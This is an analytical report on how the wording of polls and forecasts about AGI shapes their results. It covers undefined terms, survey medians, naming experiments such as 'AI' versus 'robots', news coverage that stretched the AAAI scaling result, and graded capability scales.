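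The word "consensus" makes the answers even harder to interpret. Someone who answered "unlikely" may have doubted that the technology would come, or may have thought it would come but that scientists would keep arguing about the name. A scientific consensus is in one respect a more demanding requirement than a majority of a panel, and without a definition, respondents also had to guess what the scientists would be agreeing about.

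Undefined predictions are also hard to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 prediction?"), discusses the State of AI Report that the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026. The report makes nine predictions for the next twelve months, and the last is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. He marked two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. A grader using the exam standard that Nvidia once used could perhaps have marked it correct on the day it was published, while LEAP's standard may well not be met for decades.

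Definitions can also affect decisions. According to the RAND team, participants in 2024 policy exercises made very different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An official who reads "45% think AGI is likely by 2040" doesn't know which of those recommendations the figure supports.

### Whether a precise definition still measures AGI

A common objection to precise definitions is that they add clarity by changing the question. Some definitions are easy to check but have little to do with intelligence. METR's *AGI*, an overview of the term, mentions one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% annual growth in the world economy. The first could be checked from a company's accounts, but few people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know about profits.

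Metaculus's criteria are closer to what people mean, but 80,000 Hours criticises them as too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Requiring an AI to build a model car is too strict, because robotics lags behind and an AI could do remote office work or help with research without being able to build anything. The criteria are too lenient because none of the four tests requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The November 2030 date is therefore a forecast of when an AI will pass four tests, and a newspaper that reports it as the date of AGI makes the term ambiguous again.

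The Metaculus forecast may not even be a forecast of the test results, because some forecasters may answer the question's title without working through the criteria, just as some survey respondents skip a written definition. The final decision also leaves room for judgement, since the question can be settled by a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts.

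Even a named test with a numerical threshold may not be precise enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that one definition can give both "yes" and "no" for the same system, depending on how someone measures it. For example, the AGI Society reports GPT-6 Astra's September results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents have to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. A definition of AGI that required 90% on this test would need to specify the software too.

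There may be no single idea of AGI for a definition to capture. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival technical definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word", and offers its own as a stipulation. If so, the complaint that LEAP's or Metaculus's criteria miss the real meaning of AGI is weaker, because the term has no agreed meaning. But it also means that nobody can fairly report forecasts based on those criteria as forecasts of AGI without stating the criteria.

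On balance, the case for precise definitions is stronger when polls ask for dates or probabilities. Nobody can later check the answers to a vague question or compare them with other forecasts, and respondents who dislike a definition can still say when they expect the thing it describes. The objection has more weight when polls ask the public whether AGI has arrived, because a technical definition could replace the opinion the pollster wants to measure.

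To find out how serious the problem is, a pollster could ask when a system that meets the definition will exist, then ask, "Would you call that system AGI?" If most people said yes, it would be fair to report the date as a forecast of AGI. If a third thought the definition too weak and another third thought it too strict, the date would still be a forecast of the system described, but the headline should describe that system instead of calling it AGI.

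## Does it matter whether a poll says "AGI", "human-level" or "intelligent"?

When a poll gives no definition, respondents have to rely mostly on the name. News reports often treat "AGI", "human-level AI" and "intelligent machines" as the same thing, but the words draw attention to different qualities. The evidence on how much the name matters is uneven. Researchers have run randomised experiments on names such as "AI", "robots" and "algorithm", while the most useful data on "AGI" and "human-level AI" come from a survey that asked the same people about both.

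### What respondents may picture

"General" suggests breadth. A respondent may think of one program that writes poems, fixes code and plans holidays, whether or not it does any of these as well as a person. She could also take "artificial general intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, which has existed for decades. "Human-level" requires a comparison with a person, but she has to decide which one, and YouGov's respondents gave very different answers about Donald Trump and Neil deGrasse Tyson. "Intelligent" will make some people think of solving problems and others of understanding or consciousness, and it specifies neither breadth nor level.

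Answers also depend on what people associate with "AI". For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), generative AI and language models (6%), the internet or technology in general (4%), and search engines (3%). Another 4% expressed a negative view of AI, and the remaining 39% gave a rarer answer or none.

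When asked "Has AI reached human level?", people who think of a chatbot will probably judge by how well it writes and answers questions, while those who picture *The Terminator*, one of the films people mentioned, may expect AI to have a body and a will of its own. However, Pew asked about "AI", and people could have quite different associations with "AGI", or none.

### Dates for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence

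The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked nationally representative samples of American adults about AI in 2021 and 2023. A supplementary 2023 survey of about 1,100 people asked how many years away the first AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence were. Respondents could enter a number or say that it had already happened or never would.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, by Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, explains that AIMS did not define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The institute wanted a baseline of how the public understood these words, to compare with later surveys as public discussion changed. AIMS did define large language models, "robots/AIs" and sentience, both at the start of the survey and on each page that used the terms. "Robots/AIs" were "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a physical body, that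 might exist now or in the future. Sentience was the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

| Kind of AI | Definition shown | Median years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | None | 2 |
| Human-level AI | None | 5 |
| Superintelligence | None | 5 |
| Sentient AI (main 2023 survey) | Can have positive and negative experiences | 5 |

These medians leave out people who answered "never" and count "already" as zero years, so they mix opinions about the present with forecasts. In the main survey, for example, 20.0% said that sentient AI already existed and 10.0% that it never would. Among the other 70%, who expected it in the future, the median was ten years. Including the people who said "already" halved the median to five years.

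Per 100 respondents, ten said "never", 20 said "already" and 70 forecast a date. Without the "never" answers, the median falls at about the 45th of the remaining 90. The 20 "already" answers come first, so the median is roughly the 25th of the 70 forecasts, and nearly two-thirds of the forecasters gave the same date or a later one. People who thought AGI existed in 2023 may also have lowered the two-year median for AGI considerably, so it can't be read as the typical forecast of someone who thought AGI didn't exist yet.

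When the main survey asked whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes, close to the 20.0% who answered "already" when asked how many years away sentient AI was. But 39.0% chose "not sure". The question about years had no such option, so many of these people must have entered a number they had little confidence in. The same probably happened with AGI.

### Does the order fit the definitions?

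AIMS respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, and expected human-level AI and superintelligence together. Under most definitions, AGI would arrive at about the same time as human-level AI, and superintelligence would follow. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it is hard to see how AGI in that sense could come three years before human-level AI.

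Sentience Institute concludes that the median American expects AI to become general first and to reach human-level and superhuman intelligence shortly afterwards. That forecast is coherent if people take "general" to mean "able to do many kinds of things". ChatGPT could already do many kinds of things in 2023, though often badly, and a person who noticed this could sensibly expect AGI in zero or two years and human-level AI in five. Others may have guessed the meaning of AGI from the words, or taken it to mean AI in general. All of these readings would make the AGI date earlier, and the survey didn't ask people how they understood the term.

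The questionnaire could also have encouraged people to separate the terms. Respondents who are asked about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence in the same survey may reasonably assume that the three are different and so give different numbers. Fritz Strack, Norbert Schwarz and Michaela Wänke similarly found in 1991 that students distinguished more sharply between "happiness" and "satisfaction with life" when a questionnaire presented the two questions as a pair. Another item in the AIMS supplement asked about banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which could suggest that some AGI is not smarter than humans. If people read that item first, it could have led them to give an earlier date for AGI.

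The tie between the medians for human-level AI and superintelligence doesn't show that most people expect the two to arrive together. Suppose one person gives 2 years for human-level AI and 4 for superintelligence, a second gives 5 for both, and a third gives 10 and 30. Both medians are 5, although two of the three expect human-level AI first. People also like round numbers, so many answers probably fell on exactly 5 or 10, which makes ties likely. "Never" answers were left out separately for each question, so someone who expects human-level AI but thinks superintelligence impossible counts towards only the first median, and this could have contributed to the tie. Some people may also expect the two together. An AI that matched people at everything they do well would still calculate and remember far better than they do, so it might seem superintelligent from the start.

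Round numbers may also exaggerate the difference between answers about AGI and human-level AI. If few people write 3 or 4, the median can jump from 2 to 5 when only a few percent of respondents change their answers. The full distributions would show better than the medians how differently people understood the terms.

Detailed criteria don't guarantee the expected order either. Sentience Institute compared its results with forecasts from Metaculus in December 2023. Those forecasts put AGI in August 2032, a weaker form of AGI in 2026, and superintelligence about two years after the weaker form, so superintelligence would arrive around 2028, four years before AGI. This order is possible because the 2032 question requires a machine to assemble a model car, and a superintelligence without good robotic hands might fail to do so. Another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity",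 requires only that a machine pass a test like Turing's with three human judges. The institute points out that a machine could pass if developers ran 50 such tests and one panel happened to be easy to persuade.

The Metaculus dates are in an odd order because the criteria don't match the names. The AIMS questions gave no criteria for the names, so respondents supplied their own. Someone who gives AGI two years and human-level AI five contradicts herself only if she thinks AGI means human-level AI. AIMS therefore can't establish a framing effect, but it does show that pollsters can't swap the names and expect the same date. The two-year figure is also poor evidence that in 2023 the public expected OpenAI's version of AGI by 2025.

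### What "intelligent" means to researchers

AIMS told respondents that AIs were "intelligent entities", so on its definition every AI is intelligent. By contrast, only 29% of researchers surveyed for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent. The survey collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. The largest groups included specialists in language technology, machine learning and neuroscience, and others worked in fields such as cognitive science and philosophy.

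The researchers chose which of 13 criteria were relevant to their own use of the word, and then which of them current systems lacked. The survey gave short definitions of ten criteria and told respondents to use their own definitions for the other three: language understanding, creativity and consciousness.

| Criterion | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
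| Adaptability (making sense of new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
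| Embodiment (being situated in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

About a third of these researchers, then, thought "intelligent" had something to do with consciousness. A poll that asks when machines will be intelligent would get answers from them about consciousness, which few definitions of AGI mention. But this doesn't explain why so many denied that current systems were intelligent. Even if everyone who considered consciousness relevant denied it, the 29% who said current systems were intelligent would make up only about 45% of the remaining 65% (29 ÷ 65), so most of that group would still have said no. Doubts about generalisation, adaptability and reasoning seem more important, since more than half of the sample thought current systems lacked each of these.

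Højer and colleagues found strong agreement on the leading criteria, with no significant differences by occupation, career stage or field. Support for some less popular criteria did vary by career stage. But people who shared criteria applied them differently. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers said they were not. Defining AGI by these criteria would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

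Some respondents had trouble classing things as either intelligent or not intelligent. The question had four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with none for people who were unsure. Several complained that intelligence is a matter of degree, and one wrote that they could not give a yes-or-no answer. Another objected to the notion of intelligence because of its history in eugenics and said they had chosen criteria "under duress". There were also 86 incomplete responses, many of which ended after the questions about the respondent's background. Højer and colleagues take these as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to define intelligence, though people may have abandoned the survey for other reasons, such as boredom.

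The sample came from mailing lists, social media and the team's contacts, so it probably over-represents people with strong views on the word. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and the 29% may well be higher now.

AIMS suggests that most of the public separates thinking from feeling. In the main 2023 survey, respondents rated existing AIs from 0 to 100 on four mental abilities. The averages were 67.1 for thinking analytically and 53.8 for being rational, but 36.8 for experiencing emotions and 36.5 for having feelings. People who connect the word "intelligent" with analysis will therefore answer a question about "intelligent" machines more favourably than people who connect it with an inner life.

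### Experiments that change only the name

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 American adults for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. In one experiment, they randomly assigned each person one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, they thought used that technology.

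The term made a statistically significant difference for nine of the ten applications, even after a correction for running ten tests. The effect was strongest for industrial robots. For social robots that interact with people, any differences could be due to chance. After adjusting for time spent on the survey, people who saw "automation" ticked about one more application than those who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" ticked about half an application fewer than those who saw "AI". Some respondents were not reading closely. Those who saw "robotics" but did not tick the items with "robots" in their names tended to have finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly.

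In the second experiment, people rated how much they agreed that a technology "requires careful management", from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement). A random third read about "AI", a third about "robots" and a third about "AI and robots". This time the name made no detectable difference (p = 0.146). The average was 1.49 for "AI", 0.03 lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 lower for "robots". The difference between "robots" and "AI" had a standard error of 0.05, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.19 points lower to 0.01 points higher. A small effect therefore remains possible, but one of 0.2 points or more is unlikely.

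Together, the two experiments suggest that a name can change what people picture without changing what they think should be done about it. That is plausible for careful management, because people could want it for both a chatbot and a factory robot. The statement about careful management also left little room for an effect, since 82% of respondents in the United States agreed with it and only 6% disagreed. People also tend to agree with survey statements in general. In the AIMS supplement, 71.0% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI development, and 36.7% agreed that they opposed it. The total exceeds 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both.

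Zhang and Dafoe also varied the time period in a question about whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. Respondents were randomly given 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period, and their answers did not differ significantly. Many people probably answered from a general attitude to the technology rather than the details of the question. If so, the null result for "AI" and "robots" is weak evidence about whether "AGI" and "human-level AI" would get different answers in a question about dates, where respondents have to compare a particular standard with current systems.

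The same survey found lower support for developing HLMI than for developing AI. On a scale centred on zero, average support was 0.25 for AI and 0.01 for HLMI, a clear difference given the margin of error of 0.04. The survey did not isolate the effect of the name, because everyone answered both questions and respondents read that HLMI meant machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Someone could consistently like today's AI and be wary of machines with those abilities.

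AIMS had a similar comparison in 2023. In the main survey, 76.4% agreed that torturing sentient robots/AIs was wrong, compared with 60.7% in the supplement, which left out "sentient". For legal rights, agreement was 37.7% with the word and 26.8% without it. The samples were separate, and people in the supplement had answered more questions about the dangers of AI, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, the higher agreement with "sentient" is unsurprising, because respondents were given a definition of the word that included the ability to suffer.

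A cleaner test keeps the system the same and changes only its name. Markus Langer and colleagues did this in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), with two studies of 397 and 622 people. They randomly varied the name for systems that make or support decisions, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The name affected how people rated the systems' properties, such as complexity, and how they evaluated the systems, such as how much they trusted them.

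These results are compatible with the null result on careful management because the questions were different. Langer and colleagues asked people to judge a system they knew only from a description, so the name supplied some of the missing information. A person who reads "AI" may infer that the system learns from data, while "computer program" may suggest fixed rules. A poll that asks whether "AGI" exists without defining it is closer to Langer and colleagues' questions than to a statement about careful management.

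### "Global warming" and "climate change"

The name a poll uses can change some people's answers and not others'. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was happening, using one of the two names at random. Among Republicans, 44.0% said that "global warming" was real and 60.2% said so of "climate change". Democrats' answers hardly differed, at 86.9% and 86.4%. The gap between the parties was 42.9 points when the question said "global warming" and 26.2 when it said "climate change".

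"Global warming" and "climate change" don't mean quite the same thing, though scientists generally use both for parts of the same process, so this result may not be purely a framing effect. The "global warming" question described the world's temperature as possibly "going up", and the "climate change" question described it as possibly "changing". A Republican who thought that temperatures rise and fall naturally could accept the second description and reject the first without contradicting herself. Political associations could also have contributed, because Schuldt and colleagues found that conservative think tanks preferred "global warming" on their websites and liberal ones preferred "climate change". The experiment can't separate the effect of these associations from the effect of the difference in meaning.

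Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick reported a related experiment in the same year, in which Americans rated how serious the problem was. The sample as a whole rated "global warming" and "climate change" as equally serious, but Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious and Democrats rated "global warming" as more serious. Opposite effects in different groups can therefore cancel out across a whole sample, which could also explain Zhang and Dafoe's null result for "AI" and "robots".

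Answers to questions about AGI may differ by familiarity with the term rather than by party. People who follow AI companies will have heard executives declare that AGI has arrived, and their answers may partly reflect whether they believe those executives. Executives have made fewer such claims about "human-level AI", and the phrase gives people who have never heard of AGI at least a rough standard.

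### How to test "AGI" against "human-level AI"

None of the experiments described here compared "AGI" with "human-level AI". A useful one would randomly divide respondents into four groups. Two groups would get the same question with no definition, one about "AGI" and the other about "human-level AI". The other two would get those same versions with an identical definition added. If answers differed only between the groups without a definition, people would probably be understanding the names differently. If they also differed between the groups with the definition, that would be evidence of a framing effect, provided people had read and used the definition. Each person should see only one name, to avoid suggesting, as AIMS does, that the terms must mean different things.

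Testing whether a name's effect differs between subgroups takes a larger sample than testing for the effect itself. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 780 people in a simple random sample. Testing whether the effect is 10 points larger among people familiar with the term than among the rest takes about 3,100, if the two subgroups are equal in size. Each of the four combinations of name and familiarity then contains only a quarter of the sample, and the comparison combines the random error of all four, so its variance is four times as large. A standard poll of 1,000 could miss even a large difference between subgroups.

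## Does naming a system or a specific ability change the answer?

Pollsters can ask about a label ("Does AGI exist?"), a product ("Is ChatGPT AGI?") or an ability ("Can AI prove theorems that mathematicians can't?"). Respondents need different knowledge to answer each question.

To say that AGI exists, a respondent has to think of at least one system that meets her standard. She will probably consider only one or two, although the question covers every system, including robots and models that companies haven't released. If the pollster names ChatGPT, the respondent doesn't have to come up with a system herself, and she is likely to remember her own experience of ChatGPT, such as an email it improved or a recipe it got wrong, and perhaps her opinion of OpenAI. If the pollster asks about a specific ability, such as proving theorems, she can answer without a view on what AGI means, but she has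 to know what AI has done in mathematics, which most people learn about only from the news.

If ChatGPT is AGI, then AGI exists, so consistent respondents can't say yes more often when asked whether ChatGPT is AGI than when asked whether AGI exists. They can say yes less often, because some will have another system in mind. Only a higher figure for ChatGPT would therefore be a sign of a framing effect.

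Naming specific examples can raise people's estimates. In a study published in 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Similarly, more people might call at least one AI system AGI if a poll asked about five systems one by one than if it asked only whether AGI exists. No published experiment seems to have tested this by randomly assigning some people a question about AGI in general and others a question about a named product.

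### Sentient AI and sentient ChatGPT

The closest comparison, from the 2023 AIMS survey of American adults, concerns sentience. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* reports that 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient, compared with 18.8% for existing AIs in general.

Sentience Institute surveyed 1,169 adults between April and June 2023 and a separate 1,099 in June and July, with margins of error of about three points. Even if the two questions went to different samples, the gap between the 18.8% who thought some AI was sentient and the 10% who thought ChatGPT was is too large to be chance. But it doesn't show that the name "ChatGPT" changed anyone's mind. People who believed in a sentient AI could have been thinking of a robot, a secret project or the Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, described as sentient in 2022. If the same people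 answered both questions consistently, about half of those who thought some AI was sentient thought ChatGPT was. Asking the rest which AI they meant would have shown whether they had a particular system in mind.

The proportions could be quite different for AGI. "Sentient AI" suggests film characters as much as chatbots, while someone who thought in 2023 that AGI had arrived was probably thinking of ChatGPT.

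### What a familiar name does

A randomised test from American politics suggests how a well-known name can affect answers. In September 2013 the broadcaster CNBC asked half of a sample of 812 people about "Obamacare" and the other half about the "Affordable Care Act", two names for the same health law. 12% didn't know what Obamacare was, compared with 30% for the Affordable Care Act. Obamacare had more supporters (29% versus 22%) and more opponents (46% versus 37%).

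"ChatGPT" would probably similarly draw more opinions in both directions than "large language model". Part of CNBC's result must reflect feelings about Barack Obama, though, and a product's name can also evoke feelings about the company behind it. A person who distrusts OpenAI may be reluctant to call its chatbot AGI, particularly after its president welcomed everyone to "the AGI era".

People who are familiar with a product may still be judging different systems. ChatGPT has run on a series of models since 2022, so someone who tried it once in 2023 and someone who uses it at work every day are judging very different systems. A poll about a product should therefore also ask when people last used it.

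### Which GPT-6 Astra?

Naming a model instead of a product removes some of this uncertainty, but a model's results can still depend heavily on the software used with it. On ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning.

The poll question "Can GPT-6 Astra master an unfamiliar game?" doesn't specify whether "Astra" means the model alone or the model with software that lets it keep its reasoning. The same underlying model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. The 62.7% figure allows a fair comparison between companies' models, because the standard software treats them all alike. The 99.9% figure seems better for a comparison with people, because a human player can remember what she worked out a minute ago.

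ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Other researchers doubted that Astra's scores reflected general ability at all. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, they were concerned that its records depended on heavily optimised prompts (the instructions given to the model).

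People may also credit Astra with the work of other models. In the days around the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. A respondent who had seen the headlines could easily have credited Astra with the discovery. Even the society's comparison of Astra with proposed tests of AGI uses evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game.

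### What the AAAI survey asked

Some polls name a method instead of a system. The best-known result of this kind comes from a study of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its panel of 24 researchers worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community, receiving 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment.

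In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The other 24% may not all have expected success, since scales like this often include a neutral option.

The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI reports that 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other agents that act in the physical world), or about 147 people, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning, or about 261. Most of the published percentages for ethics and safety correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, such as 58.75% (94 people) and 76.25% (122 people), which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, about 120 people doubted that scaling would work. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin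 of error of about 6.6 points, which is too small to overturn the majority but leaves its exact size uncertain. Self-selection is a bigger worry, and it could have biased the result in either direction, since both enthusiasts and critics of AGI had reason to choose the topic.

We can't tell from the answers how near respondents thought AGI was. Suppose a researcher sees a 15% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance that scaling combined with some new technique will do so first. Her total chance of AGI by 2035 is 65%, but she can still call it unlikely that scaling up current approaches will succeed. A colleague who expects scaling to work, but not until 2090, would answer "likely" because the question had no deadline.

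The survey also did not measure whether respondents thought AGI already existed. Anyone who thought so would have had no natural answer to a question about whether scaling would achieve it.

Another result from the survey suggests that many respondents were thinking about components that today's systems lack. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning. Someone with that view should doubt that enlarging today's mostly learned systems will be enough, but could still expect systems that combine learning with symbolic techniques to arrive quickly.

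The word "current" is also dated, since it referred to the methods of 2024 and early 2025. People could now disagree about whether a model such as Astra is a scaled-up version of those methods or something new. Unless they settled that, it would be hard to say whether the 76% were right, even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

### How news reports stretched the result

Several outlets narrowed "current AI approaches" to language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that the 76% doubted that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI, and The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This change is fairly harmless because language models are among the current approaches, so anyone who doubts that all of them together will reach AGI should also doubt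 that language models will do it alone.

"Dead end" is a more serious distortion, because an approach can fall short of general intelligence and still provide most of what is needed. A researcher who thinks language models need only a better memory and the ability to keep learning would have answered "unlikely" without thinking them a dead end. The Decoder itself lists memory, continual learning and long-term planning among the weaknesses that the panel identified. We can't tell from the 76% whether fixing these would mean adding to present systems or replacing them.

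Some news coverage also treated the result as a verdict on spending. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* had a headline that ended "Into a Dead End". But someone can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think the investment sensible, because a model well short of AGI can be useful and profitable. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* described the source as a "panel of hundreds" who think the field is pursuing AGI "the wrong way". The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents.

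*Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, an AFP article carried by The Star, quoted the key phrase accurately but contrasted the result with company leaders' claims that AI would soon outstrip humans. Those claims conflict with the result only if the leaders expect scaling alone to be enough. The outlets also explained AGI differently. Live Science described machines that learn as effectively as humans or better, while Landymore wrote of a general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. A headline closer to the survey would be "Most AI researchers in survey doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI".

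### Can AI solve problems that mathematicians can't?

Asking about a specific ability avoids the argument over what counts as AGI, but the wording can still mislead. For example, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), dated 21 November, asked Americans whether AI "will be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't".

The future tense suggests that AI had not yet done so, but Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* describes how it had been clear since about mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned the growth rate of certain Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can become before a pattern is unavoidable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths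 are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. On 20 November, the day before the date on YouGov's question, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, working with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that Alpöge published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day.

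A well-informed respondent could still answer yes, since an ability that AI has now it will presumably have later. But the same "yes" would come from someone who had heard nothing about these proofs and was making a guess about 2040. "No" is just as mixed:

| What the respondent thinks | Natural answer |
|---|---|
| AI has already solved such problems | Yes |
| AI has not solved any yet but will | Yes |
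| AI has solved problems that people had not solved, but people could have done so eventually | No |
| AI has solved such problems only with a mathematician's help | Yes or no |
| AI will never solve such problems | No |

The third view depends on the word "can't". Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but that doesn't mean they never could have. The fourth depends on whether "AI" includes AI working with an expert, as Claude did with Alpöge. A person could therefore accept every proof of 2026 and still answer no. The percentage who said yes doesn't measure how many people knew about the proofs or how many expected further progress.

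Wording that takes something for granted can also leave people with a false belief. In 1975 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus reported showing 150 students a film of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the students whose question did not mention a barn. Remembering a film differs from knowing the news, but a respondent with only a vague idea of AI's results might similarly conclude from "will be able to" that AI had not yet succeeded.

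The accompanying questions could have strengthened that impression. YouGov's *Daily results* lists the question beside one about who would deserve the most credit "if an AI tool is used to solve a famous unsolved math problem". Respondents who saw the credit question first would have read about the idea as a hypothetical before being asked to forecast.

A clearer version would separate knowledge from prediction. The pollster could first ask, "As far as you know, has AI helped to solve a famous mathematics problem that people had tried and failed to solve?", with "not sure" among the options, and then ask people who said no whether they expected it by 2030. By November 2026 the correct answer to the first question was yes, so anyone who said no would have either missed the news or not believed it.

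Even a correct answer about mathematics doesn't settle whether AI has reached AGI. Gowers called OpenAI's ten results extraordinarily impressive, but he didn't think language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good would, at their speed, have produced far more results. A respondent who agreed with him could answer yes to YouGov's question and no to "Is AI better than mathematicians at mathematics?" She would still have to consider every other kind of work before deciding whether AI was general.

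## What changes when respondents choose among levels instead of yes or no?

Suppose 100 people rate a new AI system from level 1 (worse than a beginner at most work) to level 5 (better than anyone at most work). Ten choose level 1, 25 choose level 2, 35 choose level 3, 20 choose level 4 and 10 choose level 5. If AGI means level 5, 10% of them think the system is AGI. The figure rises to 30% if AGI means level 4 or above, and to 65% if AGI means level 3 or above.

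All three percentages describe the same opinions. If a pollster asked these people "Is it AGI?" without a definition, each of them would have to decide the minimum level that counts as AGI. If each person chose level 3, 4 or 5, the share saying yes could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. When a pollster publishes the number of people at each level, readers can apply their own definition.

Levels can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. Suppose that a year later everyone at levels 1 and 2 has moved up by one. Those 35 people now rate the system higher, and the share at level 3 or above has risen from 65% to 90%. But the share at level 4 or above is still 30%, so a yes-or-no poll with its threshold at level 4 would show no change.

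The ratings don't show which level people would call AGI, though. To find that out, a pollster has to ask a question such as "What is the lowest level you would call AGI?"

A single level also hides uneven abilities. A system that proves theorems but can't remember last week's conversation could get a 3, and so could one that is fairly good at everything. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, the July 2026 poll that compared AI with various people, 33% said AI thinks better than the average person and 29% said worse. YouGov also asked about three kinds of question, and the answers differed in ways the overall comparison didn't show. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33% and 28%, and for creativity they were 25% and 37%.

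### Two schemes a poll could borrow

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale of this kind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper first released in 2023, rate AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they do so on a narrow set of tasks or a wide range. These are the levels for general systems:

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
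|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled" means having the ability in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its competitors at level 1. They thought these systems were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most tasks.

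Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on the scale. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI had already arrived in 2023 fits level 1, many common definitions fit level 2, and OpenAI's definition fits level 4 best. A poll using the scale could therefore report results for all three standards from one question. A respondent who put GPT-6 Astra at level 3 would count as "yes" under the first two and "no" under OpenAI's.

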